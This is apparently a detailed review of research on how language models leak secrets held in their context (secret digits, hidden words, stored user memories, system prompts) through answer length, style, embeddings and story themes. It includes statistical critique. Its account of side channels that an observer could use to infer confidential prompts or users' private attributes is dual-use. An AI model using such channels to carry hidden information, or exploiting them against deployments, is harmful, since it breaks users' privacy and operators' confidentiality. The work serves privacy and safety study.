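Deleting the digits made little difference. The score changed by three episodes or fewer in 17 of the 18 comparisons, and in the other, the embedding decoder for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost six. This is a weak test of the length decoder, because removing a few characters from an answer of several hundred words hardly changes its length. It is a better test of the style and embedding decoders, which might otherwise have relied on the digits themselves.

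Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest case of a secret leaking through something other than digits. Counting digits recovered its secret in only 16.3% of episodes, which is not statistically significant, but the embedding decoder recovered it in 61.3% even after digits were removed from the responses. Length alone reached 51.3%, and the style features alone reached 32.5%. Because an embedding mixes subject matter with wording and style, the embedding result doesn't show which of them carried the information.

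Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked most through the digits it wrote. The digit-frequency decoder recovered 70.0% of its secrets, which could mean that the model either repeated the secret or avoided it. Avoidance seems more likely, since the model never wrote its protected number in the lists where the researchers counted numbers. Yet a decoder using length alone still recovered 57.5% of the secrets, whether or not the digits were included in the length.

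The embedding decoder did no better than chance on Gemini 3.1 Pro, even when given the full answers. A simple count of the digits in those answers identified the secret in 70% of episodes, so the decoder missed information that was in the text. Its failure is therefore little evidence that the model's wording or subject matter was independent of the secret.

GPT-5.4 leaked the digit through length (41.3%) but not detectably through style or embeddings. Style may not have revealed the digit because stylometric features are often rates, such as commas per sentence, which stay the same when a model writes more text in the same manner. The null result for embeddings agrees with Holtzman and West, who could not identify the secret word used for GPT-5.4's stories better than chance when the word was in the system prompt (42%, where chance is 50%).

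On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the length decoder again scored highest, with 55.0% after digit-stripping, but style and embeddings also worked, at 37.5% and 35.0%. GPT-5.4 nano's scores were all low, and its best was 26.3%, again from length.

Fairoze and colleagues conclude that the dominant channel depends on the model. Large contrasts, such as the difference between embeddings and length for GPT-5.4, support this, but smaller ones don't. For Opus, the embedding decoder beat the length decoder by eight episodes out of 80, or 10 percentage points, and each score has a margin of error of about 11 points. The length decoder was the only one of the four that worked on every model.

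The results also only partly support the paper's claim that more capable models leak more. GPT-5.4 leaked more than the smaller GPT-5.4 nano. But Google's smaller model, Flash-Lite, had the highest score in the table, well above any of Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores, and Sonnet leaked about as much through length as Opus did.

No decoder used only formatting, such as headings, bullet points or bold type, so the experiment can't show whether formatting carries any information of its own. Some of the 22 style features may measure formatting, and answers full of headings and bullet points may differ in length from those in plain paragraphs.

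### Could the scores be luck?

A decoder that guesses at random will get eight of 80 episodes right on average, but sometimes it will do better. The probability that it gets 13 or more right is

$$P(X \geq 13) = \sum_{j=13}^{80} \binom{80}{j}\, 0.1^{j}\, 0.9^{80-j} \approx 0.054$$

Opus's digit-frequency score of 16.3% is 13 correct guesses out of 80. It just misses the usual 5% significance threshold, and one more correct guess would have lowered the p-value to 2.7%. Opus's digits may still reveal something, because 80 episodes are too few to distinguish a small leak from none.

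The table contains 42 scores, and with that many, one or two might pass the threshold by luck. Thirty-four of them pass. The paper applies no correction for the number of tests, but a simple one, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by 42. The bar then becomes 0.12%, which takes 18 correct guesses, or 22.5%. (Seventeen correct guesses have a probability of 0.21%.)

Thirty scores meet the stricter threshold. The four that drop out are GPT-5.4's digit frequency, both of GPT-5.4 nano's style scores, and nano's embedding score without digits. Every model still has at least one score above the threshold after digits are stripped, so the central finding holds. The paper's remark that a correction would only strengthen its conclusion is true only of the controls, where the researchers hoped to find nothing significant.

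As in the experiment with lists of numbers, the controls used shuffled secrets. The 42 control scores range from 3.8% to 16.3% and average 9.5%, and none is significant. The highest is for GPT-5.4 nano's length without digits, which also gave nano its best real score. The real decoder beat the control there by only eight episodes, so the evidence for nano is the weakest of the six.

Shuffling the secrets can't rule out every artefact. Suppose the researchers had collected all the answers for one digit on Monday and all those for another on Tuesday, and the provider had updated the model overnight. The real decoders could then have learned to tell the two days' answers apart, and shuffling would have destroyed that pattern along with any real effect of the digit. Collecting the answers in random order would prevent this, but the appendix doesn't give the order.

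The binomial test also assumes that the 80 guesses are independent. If several episodes share answers, a chance pattern in those answers could produce several correct guesses at once, and the true probability of scoring this well by luck would be higher than the calculated one. The best scores are so far above chance that they would probably remain significant, but nano's might not.

### The leak in bits

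An accuracy of 61.3% implies that the answers from Opus carried at least about 1.1 bits of information about the digit, out of a possible 3.32. The calculation uses Fano's inequality, with an error rate of 0.3875:

$$3.32 - 0.96 - 1.23 \approx 1.13 \text{ bits}$$

This floor is uncertain because the sample is small. The decoder guessed correctly 49 times out of 80, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 71%, which would put the floor between about 0.75 and 1.5 bits. Calculated the same way, the floor is about 1.9 bits for Flash-Lite's digit-stripped embeddings, 0.5 bits for the length of GPT-5.4's answers and 0.15 bits for the length of nano's.

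These figures are lower bounds on the total information about the digit in everything a decoder read before making one guess. Leaking 1.1 bits in a single email would be alarming, but the leak would be much slower if it were spread over hundreds of answers.

### How many answers one guess uses

The appendix is unclear about whether each guess uses the answer to one prompt or the answers to all 178. It calls the 80 test units "(prompt, secret) episodes", which suggests one prompt answered under one secret. But it also explains that the 22 faulty prompts were removed for all models so that each would have "an identical feature space". This makes most sense if every prompt adds its own features to one combined list, and each guess uses the whole list.

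Measurements of how much answer lengths vary make the second reading more plausible. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, sent the same prompts 20 times to two small open models. For the WildChat prompts, the standard deviation of the length was 10% to 47% of the average. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Length Prediction*, generated 16 answers per prompt with two other small models. A typical answer differed from the median length by 12% to 18%, and for some prompts the longest answer was two to four times the median. Length is therefore a noisy signal, although the six commercial models' answers may vary less.

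A rough calculation gives the size of the differences that a length decoder would need. Suppose that each of the ten digits has its own average length, that these averages are evenly spaced at a distance $d$, and that actual lengths follow a bell curve around them with standard deviation $\sigma$. A decoder that picks the nearest average is right with probability

$$\frac{1 + 9\,[\,2\Phi(d/2\sigma) - 1\,]}{10}$$

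where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $x$ standard deviations. Even spacing is the best case, because it gives the highest accuracy for a given distance between the shortest and the longest average. To reach 57.5%, the score for Gemini 3.1 Pro, neighbouring averages must be about 1.44 standard deviations apart.

WildChat's own answers average about 440 tokens. If the standard deviation for one question is 20% of that, the digits would have to change the average length by these amounts:

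| Answers averaged per guess | Gap between neighbouring digits | Gap between shortest and longest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 tokens | 1,140 tokens |
| 10 | 40 tokens | 360 tokens |
| 178 | 9 tokens | 85 tokens |

Changing one digit in a system prompt seems very unlikely to add over a thousand tokens to the average answer. A difference of 85 tokens between the two most extreme digits, or about a fifth of an answer, is still surprisingly large, but a model could plausibly produce it without anyone noticing. The required differences would be even smaller if the decoder learned a separate pattern for each question, but larger if it didn't know the question, because lengths vary far more between questions than between repeated answers to the same question.

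The digit-frequency score for Gemini 3.1 Pro supports the same conclusion. Even if the model never wrote its secret digit, an observer would need an answer with about 21 evenly mixed digits to identify the missing one 70% of the time, and few answers to requests for writing help contain that many.

Each guess probably draws on many answers, though only the authors can confirm this. If it draws on all 178, the 1.1 bits from Opus could average as little as 0.006 bits per answer. Someone who intercepts one email would then learn almost nothing about the digit, but someone with access to a public chatbot could still collect 178 answers in an afternoon by asking harmless questions.

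### The conflict with the open-ended requests

The same paper reports that no model leaked anything detectable about two-digit secrets when given open-ended requests, such as those for recipes and box scores. That seems to contradict the WildChat result, in which all six models leaked a digit when answering even more ordinary questions. The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the discrepancy.

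The amount of evidence may matter most. The researchers scored the open-ended requests one template at a time, with at most ten answers per secret. If each answer leaks about 0.006 bits, ten leak about 0.06. The remaining uncertainty about a two-digit secret would then fall from 6.64 bits to 6.58, which rounds to 6.6, the same value the paper's chart shows when there is no leak. Those answers could therefore contain a weak signal that the chart doesn't show.

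The decoders also differed. For the open-ended requests, a small language model read the text and had to discover any useful pattern itself, while the decoder in the WildChat experiment received the response length directly. A language model trained to guess digits from text may not learn to measure the text's length.

Measuring the remaining uncertainty in bits could also have hidden a small leak, because this measure penalises a decoder for being confident and wrong. A decoder can be right slightly more often than chance and still appear to have learned nothing. In the test of different confidentiality instructions, the decoder for GPT-5.4 nano scored between 10.65 and 11.52 bits, worse than the 6.64 bits for a decoder that ignores the answers.

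Finally, a one-digit secret is easier to learn because it has ten possible values instead of 100, so the same number of training answers provides ten times as many examples of each. Running the length decoder on the existing answers to the open-ended requests would help show which of these differences matters. If the decoder found nothing there, even after pooling the answers to all the templates, an artefact in the WildChat data would become more plausible.

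### Why length might depend on a digit

Suppression alone doesn't explain the length channel. For five of the six models, the length decoder did as well or better after all digits were deleted from the answers. If the answers differed in length only because the models avoided writing the secret digit, deleting the digits would have removed most of that difference.

The results for Sonnet 4.6 are another reason for doubt. When the researchers used one fixed decoder on its lists of numbers, they recovered only 11% of the digits of a two-digit secret, about the chance rate. Yet the length of its ordinary answers revealed a one-digit secret more than half the time. The experiments are too different for an exact comparison, but a model can evidently leave a strong trace in the length of its answers without leaving one in its numbers.

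Fairoze and colleagues attribute the leak to "each model's own generation behaviour", which doesn't identify a mechanism. The three mechanisms below are conjectures, and the experiment tests none of them.

Avoiding a digit could change the structure of an answer. A model that avoids writing 4 might end a numbered list after three items, or use bullet points or plain paragraphs instead. Stripping out the digits would not restore the missing items. If this is the cause, low digits should be easier to detect than high ones, because far more lists reach item 3 than item 9, and the effect should be strongest for questions that invite a list.

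A second possibility is anchoring, the tendency of judgements to shift towards an irrelevant number. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) studied this effect in small open models answering multiple-choice questions. A 9 in the system prompt might similarly lead a model to give more examples or steps than a 2 would, in which case answers should get longer as the digit increases. But the experiment doesn't involve length, and choosing among fixed numerical options is very different from deciding when to stop writing.

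It's also possible that each digit has its own arbitrary effect on length. Each digit is a different token, and it could slightly change the probability of every later token, including the marker that ends the answer. If so, the leak shouldn't depend on secrecy, and a version number in the system prompt would leak just as well as a secret code. The WildChat experiment never gives the model a digit it is free to mention, so it can't separate the effect of hiding a digit from the effect of having one in the context.

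If the effect of a 7 is arbitrary and depends on the surrounding words, the leak would be harder to exploit, because a decoder trained on one system prompt might fail on another that contains the same digit. An observer would then need to know, at least roughly, how the deployment's instructions are worded. Fairoze and colleagues varied the wording in their experiment with lists of numbers, but they report no such test for length, style or embeddings.

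The average answer length for each digit would help distinguish these explanations. A steady rise from 0 to 9 would favour anchoring, large differences confined to the low digits would favour the numbered lists, and an irregular pattern would favour the arbitrary explanation. The researchers must have had these lengths to train the decoder, but the appendix reports only the decoder's accuracy.

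## Secret words that shape the stories a model writes

A word such as "violin" has many associations that can show up in a model's answer, such as strings, orchestras and polished wood, while a digit has few. Holtzman and West gave seven models a secret word of this kind, told them not to reveal it, and asked for a short story. For five of the seven, a second model could match stories to words 64% to 79% of the time (chance is 50%).

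### The writer, the reader and the fifteen words

A writer model with a secret word in its system prompt writes a story of five to eight paragraphs, about 450 words on average. A reader model, by default the same model without the secret in its context, then takes one of two tests. In the choice test, it sees two stories written with different secret words in the prompt and picks the one whose prompt contained a given word. In the naming test, it sees one story and has up to 20 guesses at the word, and it can see its earlier wrong guesses.

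Unlike the trained decoders in the digit experiments, this reader was never given stories labelled with their secrets. It can match a story about an orchestra to "violin", but it can't learn that a certain model's stories happen to run long when the secret is "copper".

Five of the 15 words are objects (umbrella, lighthouse, violin, cactus, telescope), five are abstract (justice, patience, entropy, nostalgia, freedom) and five are meant to be neutral (bracket, Tuesday, copper, margin, invoice). The writer works under one of five conditions:

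- **Not suppressed:** the prompt states the word and doesn't ask for secrecy.
- **Don't reveal:** the model must not mention the word, refer to it or hint at it.
- **Actively hide:** the model must write about something completely unrelated and avoid any theme, image or word choice that could be associated with the secret.
- **Decoy:** the model must not mention the word and should focus on a second word instead.
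- **No secret:** the prompt says only that the model is a creative writer.

Readers tend to favour whichever story comes first. When Holtzman and West showed each pair of stories in only one order, DeepSeek V3.2 picked the first story 76% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it 72% of the time. They therefore showed every pair in both orders, so that a reader that always picks the first story is right half the time. They also asked about both words in each pair. This cancels a general preference for one of the stories, because a reader that picks the same story for both words is right once and wrong once. Fifteen words make 105 pairs, and two questions per pair, each asked in two orders, make 420 comparisons per model.

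### Stories that point towards the word

No story contained its own secret word. The table gives the percentage of correct choices when both stories had secrets, and the number of words the reader named in 30 attempts under the "don't reveal" instruction.

| Writer and reader | Don't reveal | Actively hide | Words named, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3 | 26.7 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1 | 25.0 | 14 |
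| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6 | 47.5 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5 | 26.0 | 8 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9 | 30.3 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6 | 21.0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9 | 8.8 | 1 |

Some stories make the secret word obvious. The reader guessed "lighthouse" on the first try from Opus's story about a spiral staircase and a great lens, and "violin" on the first try from Sonnet's story about a stringed instrument. Opus's story for "cactus" was less direct, and the reader needed nine guesses. In it, a woman drives through sun-scorched land to Arizona and finds a greenhouse full of succulents.

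The two tests measure different things. Opus's words were the easiest to name, but Llama's stories were slightly easier to match. The reader could detect Grok's words in the choice test but named only one of them. A story can hint at its secret word enough for a reader to choose between two candidates, but not enough for the reader to pick the word out of a whole dictionary.

Holtzman and West also paired each story with one written without a secret, and Opus correctly picked the one with the secret in 80.2% of those comparisons. The prompt in the appendix tells Opus which word to look for, so the result probably doesn't show that a reader can tell that a story has a secret without knowing the word, although the paper's main text describes the comparison as a test of whether a story has any secret at all.

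The 420 comparisons reuse the same 15 stories, so they aren't independent. Even if the secret had no influence on GPT-5.4's stories, the story written with "bracket" as the secret word could happen to fit that word less well than any of the other 14 do, and the reader would then be wrong in all 28 comparisons about it. By chance alone, a single word's score could easily be anywhere between 0% and 100%, with a standard deviation of about 31 points, and the average over 15 words would have a standard deviation of up to about 8 points. The paper's significance tests treat the comparisons as independent, which implies a standard deviation of only 2.4 points.

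By this rougher standard, the scores for Llama, Opus and DeepSeek are still more than three standard deviations above chance, and Sonnet's is about two and a half above. Grok's score is suggestive. GPT-5.4's 41.9% and Gemini's 44.6% could be luck. Holtzman and West call GPT-5.4's result systematic because its reader was always right about "entropy" and always wrong about "bracket", but stories unrelated to their secrets would also produce such extremes.

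Better evidence for GPT-5.4 comes from two further sets of 15 words. One was a random sample of common English nouns, and the model chose the other itself. GPT-5.4 scored 41.0% and 32.6% on these, so it fell below chance on three separate sets of stories. The other four models in that comparison stayed above chance on both sets, but they scored only 60% to 70% on the random nouns, which include "pair" and "absence".

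### Hiding instructions push stories away from the word

A score reliably below 50% still indicates a leak, because the reader is detecting a real difference between the stories but interpreting it the wrong way round. Under the "actively hide" instruction, GPT-5.4 picked the right story only 8.8% of the time, so an observer who always chose the other story would be right 91.2% of the time. By Fano's inequality, each comparison then reveals at least 0.57 of a possible 1 bit. For Opus under the milder instruction, where the score was 78.1%, each comparison reveals at least 0.24 bits.

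The stories suggest how this happens. While hiding the word "patience", Opus wrote about a man who hurls a plate against a wall, drives at more than ninety and smashes a desk. While hiding "freedom", Sonnet wrote about a woman who stays in her kitchen while the snow falls and her letter goes unfinished. A reader asked which story belongs to "patience" looks for something slow and calm, and almost any other story fits that better than the one Opus wrote.

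Six of the seven models fell well below chance under this instruction, but DeepSeek scored 47.5%. Its stories may have been close to neutral, or it may have written towards some words and away from others, which would also average out near 50%. Either way, DeepSeek is a counterexample to the paper's claim that current models can't be neutral about a secret.

To exploit the inversion, an observer must know that the model steers its stories away from its secret. Holtzman and West reversed the answers after seeing the scores, but a real observer could learn the direction beforehand by planting secrets in its own account, as in the predicate inference game. Warning the reader works less well. When the researchers told readers to look for conspicuous absences, scores rose from 25.0% to 59.5% for Opus, from 30.3% to 69.8% for Grok, and from 8.8% to 42.9% for GPT-5.4. The new GPT-5.4 score is closer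 to chance, which makes it less useful to someone who knows to reverse the answers.

Under the stricter instruction, however, readers could almost never name the word. Across the seven models, they named 2 secrets in 210 attempts, compared with 45 in 210 under the milder instruction. This fits with the inversion, because a story about a furious man in a fast car is far in meaning from "patience" but also from thousands of other words. That distance is evidence only to an observer who already has the word in mind. The stricter instruction therefore protects a secret from an observer with no idea what it might be, but not from one with a short list of candidates.

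Sonnet 4.6 set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories under the strict instruction mainly in a lighthouse, including those for "violin", "bracket", "copper" and "entropy". Several have nearly the same opening. But it set the story for "lighthouse" in a hospital waiting room. An observer who knows this habit can learn from a missing lighthouse, as with the missing number in a list. Only four or five of the 15 stories lack a lighthouse, and one of them is the story for "lighthouse", so one such story raises the probability of that secret from 1 in 15 to at least 1 in 5. Further stories from the same deployment would probably raise it more.

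The habit can't explain Sonnet's low score, though. Even if the reader had got all 28 comparisons about "lighthouse" wrong and guessed on the rest, it would still have been right 46.7% of the time, but it was right only 26.0% of the time. Because of the habit, a lighthouse in one of Sonnet's stories is also weak evidence that the secret is "lighthouse".

### Tasks, prompts and model size

Stories leak the secret word much more than short jokes do. When Holtzman and West asked for jokes, which averaged 12 words, readers scored between 46% and 55%. Opus told the same joke about scientists and atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets, and a joke about a librarian for the other four. Neither joke's subject points to a particular word.

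Even so, the jokes may reveal something about the secret. Without a secret, Opus told the librarian joke all 15 times. A decoder that had learned this could infer from the atoms joke that the system prompt contained a secret, or at least that it wasn't the plain instruction to be a creative writer. If each secret always led to the same joke, the choice of joke would also narrow down the word, because "cactus", "entropy", "nostalgia" and "patience" produced the librarian joke. But Opus told only one joke per secret, so that split could be accidental. An untrained reader would miss these patterns, since the librarian joke doesn't suggest a word like "cactus".

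Factors other than the length of the text also matter. Jokes with a long set-up were about as long as stories, and readers matched them 72% of the time for Sonnet and 70% for DeepSeek, but only 60% for Opus and 57% for Llama. Five-paragraph essays were only slightly shorter, at about 380 words, yet four of the five models scored between 45% and 53%, while Llama scored 71%. Llama seems to have revealed the secret word through its choice of topic, as when it wrote about live music when the word was "violin". Holtzman and West suggest that the fixed structure of an essay leaves less room for the secret to influence the text, but they didn't vary the structure separately from the task.

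Leakage also increased when the secret was in the user's message instead of the system prompt. It rose from 78% to 94% for DeepSeek and from 71% to 87% for Sonnet, but hardly changed for Opus. GPT-5.4 went from 42% to 56%, so whether its stories lean toward or away from the secret word may depend on where the word appears.

When the prompt didn't ask for secrecy, four of the five models tested scored between 97% and 100%. The "don't reveal" instruction therefore removed much of the leakage from Llama, DeepSeek and Sonnet. Opus scored 78% with or without the instruction. In the experiments with secret digits, by contrast, more forceful wording was associated with more leakage in some models.

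Small models appeared to leak little or nothing. Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) showed no detectable leakage, while one with 70 billion scored 84%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 59%, and the 12-billion and 27-billion models scored 83–84%.

These figures don't separate how much a small model's stories leak from how well the model detects the clues, because each small model read its own stories by default. The stories may contain clues that it can't pick up. Holtzman and West tested other readers on the five main models. Opus matched DeepSeek's stories correctly 87% of the time, better than DeepSeek's own 78%. DeepSeek matched Llama 4's stories only 64% of the time, against 79% for Llama itself. Those results show that the text contains a signal that models other than the writer can read. Having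 Opus read the small models' stories would show whether they leak less.

### Decoy words

In the decoy condition, the model had to hide one word, such as "violin", while the prompt told it to concentrate on another, such as "copper". Llama's stories then no longer revealed the secret (a score of 51%) but did reveal the decoy (71%). For Opus and DeepSeek, the score for the secret fell by 16 to 19 points, and readers could identify the decoy 58% to 74% of the time. Sonnet showed no such shift.

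The decoy results also bear on why stories leak. In 75 naming tests, the reader found the real secret 12 times, the decoy 9 times and never both. Holtzman and West take this as a sign that a model writes towards one concept at a time, but the numbers are too small to support that. If finding the secret and finding the decoy were unrelated, the reader would find both in only one or two tests on average, and there would be about a 19% chance of no test in which it found both.

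### Semantic leakage without a secret

Irrelevant words in a prompt can also affect a model's output when the model hasn't been asked to keep a secret. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues named this semantic leakage in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024). In their title example, GPT-4o is told that a man likes yellow and completes the sentence about his job with "school bus driver". The researchers wrote 109 such prompts and, for each, a control prompt without the irrelevant concept. They counted how often the answer to the original prompt was closer in meaning to the concept than the answer to the control was. With no leakage, this would happen 50% of the time. For all 13 models, it happened between 61% and 86% of the time, depending on the model and the measure of similarity.

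They also asked GPT-4o for stories about children with meaningful names. For example, a child named Coral lived in a seaside town and met crabs and dolphins. Across 23 names, the rate was 61% to 79%. Holtzman and West's condition without secrecy is much the same experiment. They add an instruction to hide the word and a reader that tries to recover it.

The concept need not relate to the person the model is writing about. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) gave nine models prompts in which one man likes koalas and the question is what another man likes to eat. The concept still leaked into all nine models' answers, and four models leaked more than when both sentences were about the same man. If a word's presence is enough, a secret word in a system prompt can affect a story even if nothing connects it to the plot.

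Work on semantic leakage also gives a reason to doubt that small models are safe. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (Smilga, 2025) tested Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters and found that all of them leaked. It measured similarity with separate embedding models, so the result didn't depend on a small model's reading ability. The smallest model generally leaked least, partly because it often continued a sentence the same way whatever colour the prompt mentioned. But the 3-billion-parameter model usually scored higher for leakage than the 7-billion one, mostly because it repeated words from the prompt. None of these models was told to hide anything.

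### Forbidden words that become more likely

Researchers have also studied whether telling a model not to mention something makes it more likely to do so. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) describes this as a known failure of language models. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, measured it in nine open models. Each prompt introduced a topic, told the model not to mention a certain word and continued with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. They then computed the probability that the forbidden word would come next. In most models, this probability was higher after shorter stretches of text than after the longest ones, a pattern they call ironic rebound.

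Their main measure doesn't isolate the effect of the ban, because it compares a recent ban with the same ban further back in the text. A word that a model has just read may be more likely to recur whether or not the prompt forbids it. One of the two largest models, GPT-OSS-20B, also showed little rebound or even the reverse.

Holtzman and West present their hiding condition as evidence of a related phenomenon, but rebound makes the forbidden word more likely to appear. In the stories, the word never appeared, and the strictest instruction moved even the subject matter away from it. Both bans detectably affected the text, but in different directions.

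### Attention and limited randomness

Holtzman and West propose that secrets leak because of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. To avoid a word, the model must attend to it, and the word can then influence choices unrelated to avoiding it. If a story about an office and a story about an orchestra are equally good, a hidden "violin" may lead the model to choose the orchestra.

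In the paper's own control, four models leaked more when the prompt didn't ask for secrecy, so the effort to avoid a word can't be the main reason that stories lean towards it. Having the word in the context is enough for that to happen. The effort to avoid a word better explains the inversion, since a model can't steer away from violins in particular without using the information that the word is "violin".

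Studies of model internals give mixed support. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* reports that when Llama-3.1-8B obeyed a ban on a concept, its text stayed slightly closer in meaning to that concept than text from prompts that never mentioned it. On average, however, the model attended less to the concept's words when the concept was banned than when it was required. Only some attention heads (the units that carry out attention) attended more under a ban. These findings are correlational, but Mann and colleagues tested causation by disabling heads one at a time. They found that 15 to 20 heads typically accounted for at least 80% of the forbidden word's rebound. Their test covered only the word itself in an open model, and nobody seems to have done the same for themes in stories by the commercial models.

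The trace also shows because current models add too little randomness to hide it. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared base models with versions trained to be helpful assistants. In a game of hide-and-seek against an opponent that knew the model's probabilities, the 70-billion-parameter base model lost 25% of rounds and Meta's instruction-trained version lost 69%. West also co-authored the story experiment, so this isn't independent support. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) also reports that such training concentrates probability on fewer continuations early in an answer, where a story's setting usually appears.

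Gonen and colleagues found that instruction-trained Llama models leaked more than their base versions, though the difference wasn't statistically significant for one pair. Lower temperatures, which make a model's choices less random, generally increased leakage in the Llama models, but they found no clear effect of temperature in the GPT models.

But low randomness can also prevent leakage, as the short jokes show. The mutual information between the secret $S$ and the text $R$ can also be written as

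$$I(S;R) = H(R) - H(R \mid S)$$

where $H(R)$ is the total variety of the texts and $H(R \mid S)$ is the variety that remains when the secret is fixed. A model that tells one joke whatever the secret has no variety of either kind and leaks nothing. A story leaks when its setting could have been many things but the secret largely determines which. The explanation therefore needs to be more specific: what matters is how little a model's stories vary under the same secret, and an experiment with one story per word can't measure that.

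Holtzman and West also describe a finite "entropy budget", in which the output can't be more unpredictable than the input. This isn't literally true of their own set-up, because the models writing the stories ran at a temperature of 1.0 and sampling added randomness at every token. The idea does predict that a longer and more varied prompt would hide the secret among other influences, but they didn't test this. If it is true, a one-line system prompt with a single secret word is close to the worst case for leakage, and real system prompts would leak less.

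### From single words to real secrets

Confidential information is rarely a single noun. Holtzman and West illustrate the danger with a hypothetical financial assistant that must not mention its company's lack of capital and then uses phrases such as "running out of money" in a report on another subject. They didn't measure anything like this, and a report is closer to their essays, which mostly didn't leak, than to their stories.

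All the readers were models. The authors say they can informally tell which stories carry a secret, but they haven't tested human readers. People can evidently notice such associations when asked to look for them. In a study by Gonen and colleagues, two raters who didn't know the study's purpose found semantic leakage at a rate of 67% in answers from Llama-3-70B-Instruct. But the raters were shown the concept and compared short answers, which is much easier than inferring an unknown word from a story.

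Holtzman and West could identify the signal in the stories' subject matter: their settings, objects and moods. Some of this comes so close to describing the secret that it may count as an echo. The secret word might also affect the stories' length, sentence rhythm or punctuation, but the researchers didn't isolate any of these, and an untrained reader would have no reason to connect longer sentences with "copper".

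## Detecting which memories or system prompt a model was given

An observer who already has a particular text in mind only has to decide whether the model had it in its context, not reconstruct it from the model's output. For example, a company that receives emails from somebody's AI assistant might want to know whether the assistant has a stored note that its user is pregnant, or a developer might suspect that a competitor's chatbot runs on a copy of the developer's own system prompt. The system prompt is usually easier to detect because its instructions apply to every answer, while a stored memory is one fact among many and isn't needed for most tasks.

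### The CIMemories benchmark

For their test with user memories, Fairoze and colleagues used *CIMemories*, a benchmark by Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025). "CI" stands for contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of its setting. For example, mentioning a person's high blood pressure is appropriate in a letter to a doctor but not in one to a financial adviser.

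The benchmark contains ten invented people with an average of 147 attributes each, covering areas such as health, money, legal trouble and relationships. Each person comes with about 45 writing tasks, such as a loan application or a message to a probation officer. The researchers had GPT-5 judge whether each attribute belonged in each message from three viewpoints, ranging from very protective of privacy to unconcerned about it, and kept only the unanimous verdicts.

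To score a model, the researchers put a person's memories in its context, ask it to write the message, and have a second model, DeepSeek-R1, list the attributes that the message reveals. An attribute counts as a violation if it appears where it doesn't belong in any of five attempts at any task. By this strict measure, violations ranged from 14.8% of attributes for GPT-4o to 69.1% for Qwen-3 32B, with GPT-5 at 25.1%. These models date from 2025 or earlier. *It Takes Two* (2026) reported a training method that kept violations below 5% in a small Qwen model, compared with about 26% without it.

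However, these figures count only what a message reveals to a reader. A model with no violations might still write a slightly different loan application for a pregnant user.

### A classifier for fifteen memories

Fairoze and colleagues looked for such differences in messages by Claude Opus 4.6. They chose 15 attributes of one person from the benchmark and gave the model random selections of them as memories, along with the benchmark's tasks. Each memory is one predicate in the predicate inference game. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to decide from a message whether a given memory had been in the context. For comparison, they had DeepSeek-R1 look for explicit repetition of the memory, without training it on Opus's messages.

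The trained classifier flagged 63.8% of the memories that were present and 31.9% of those that were absent. Its advantage, the difference between the two rates, was 0.319. The judge flagged 8.2% of present memories and 2.4% of absent ones, for an advantage of 0.058.

Comparing the advantages of 0.319 and 0.058 overstates the classifier's superiority, because the judge raises an alarm much less often. When the researchers matched the classifier to the judge's false-alarm rate of 2.4% of absent memories, it detected 14.0% of those present, 1.7 times the judge's rate. Its advantage fell to 0.116, which is twice the judge's instead of five and a half times. The signal is also weak in absolute terms. If a memory is present half the time, the classifier's output at its default threshold provides about 0.07 bits of information out of a possible 1.

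The paper illustrates the result with an email in which Opus explains an employee's changing productivity to a review committee. One memory in the context was that the user had taken four days of leave to attend court. The email mentions the four days, and both the classifier and the judge detected this memory. Only the classifier detected another memory, that the user had read two books about adoption, which the email never discusses. This second detection is weak evidence by itself, because the classifier also flags nearly a third of absent memories. It is only twice as likely to flag a memory that is present as one that is absent.

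### What an alarm would mean for a real user

Most people don't have any particular sensitive attribute, so many of the classifier's alarms would be false. If a share $\pi$ of users have the attribute, the probability that an alarm is right is

$$\frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. The table applies this to 1,000 users, 100 of whom have the attribute in their assistant's memory:

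| | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Users missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, default threshold | 64 | 287 | 18% | 36 |
| Classifier, strict threshold | 14 | 22 | 39% | 86 |
| Judge | 8 | 22 | 28% | 92 |

An alarm at the default threshold raises the probability that the user has the attribute from 10% to 18%. An alarm at the strict threshold raises it to 39%, but the classifier then misses 86 of the 100 users who have the attribute. Neither alarm would justify a conclusion about one person, but an insurer or advertiser that only wanted to rank many people by risk could still profit from the classifier.

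Several messages from the same assistant would provide more evidence. If the classifier's errors were independent, alarms on three messages in a row would raise the probability from 10% to 47%. The errors probably aren't independent, though, because the user's other memories influence all the messages.

### What the classifier might have learned

The experiment doesn't separate style from content. The judge looks for explicit repetition, so the classifier could beat it just by recognising paraphrases and hints. For example, messages about "family commitments" might be more common when the adoption books are in the context. For secret digits, Fairoze and colleagues repeated the test with only the length or punctuation of the messages, but they didn't do so here. Their result shows that a trained classifier detects more than this judge does, but not that the additional information is in the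 style of the text.

Some of the detected memories may not be leaks. The researchers wanted to know whether memories that are irrelevant to a task still influence the output, but their classifier has to detect any memory that was present, relevant or not. The four days of leave, for example, are arguably worth mentioning when explaining a drop in productivity. The published scores don't distinguish such cases from memories that should not have appeared in the message.

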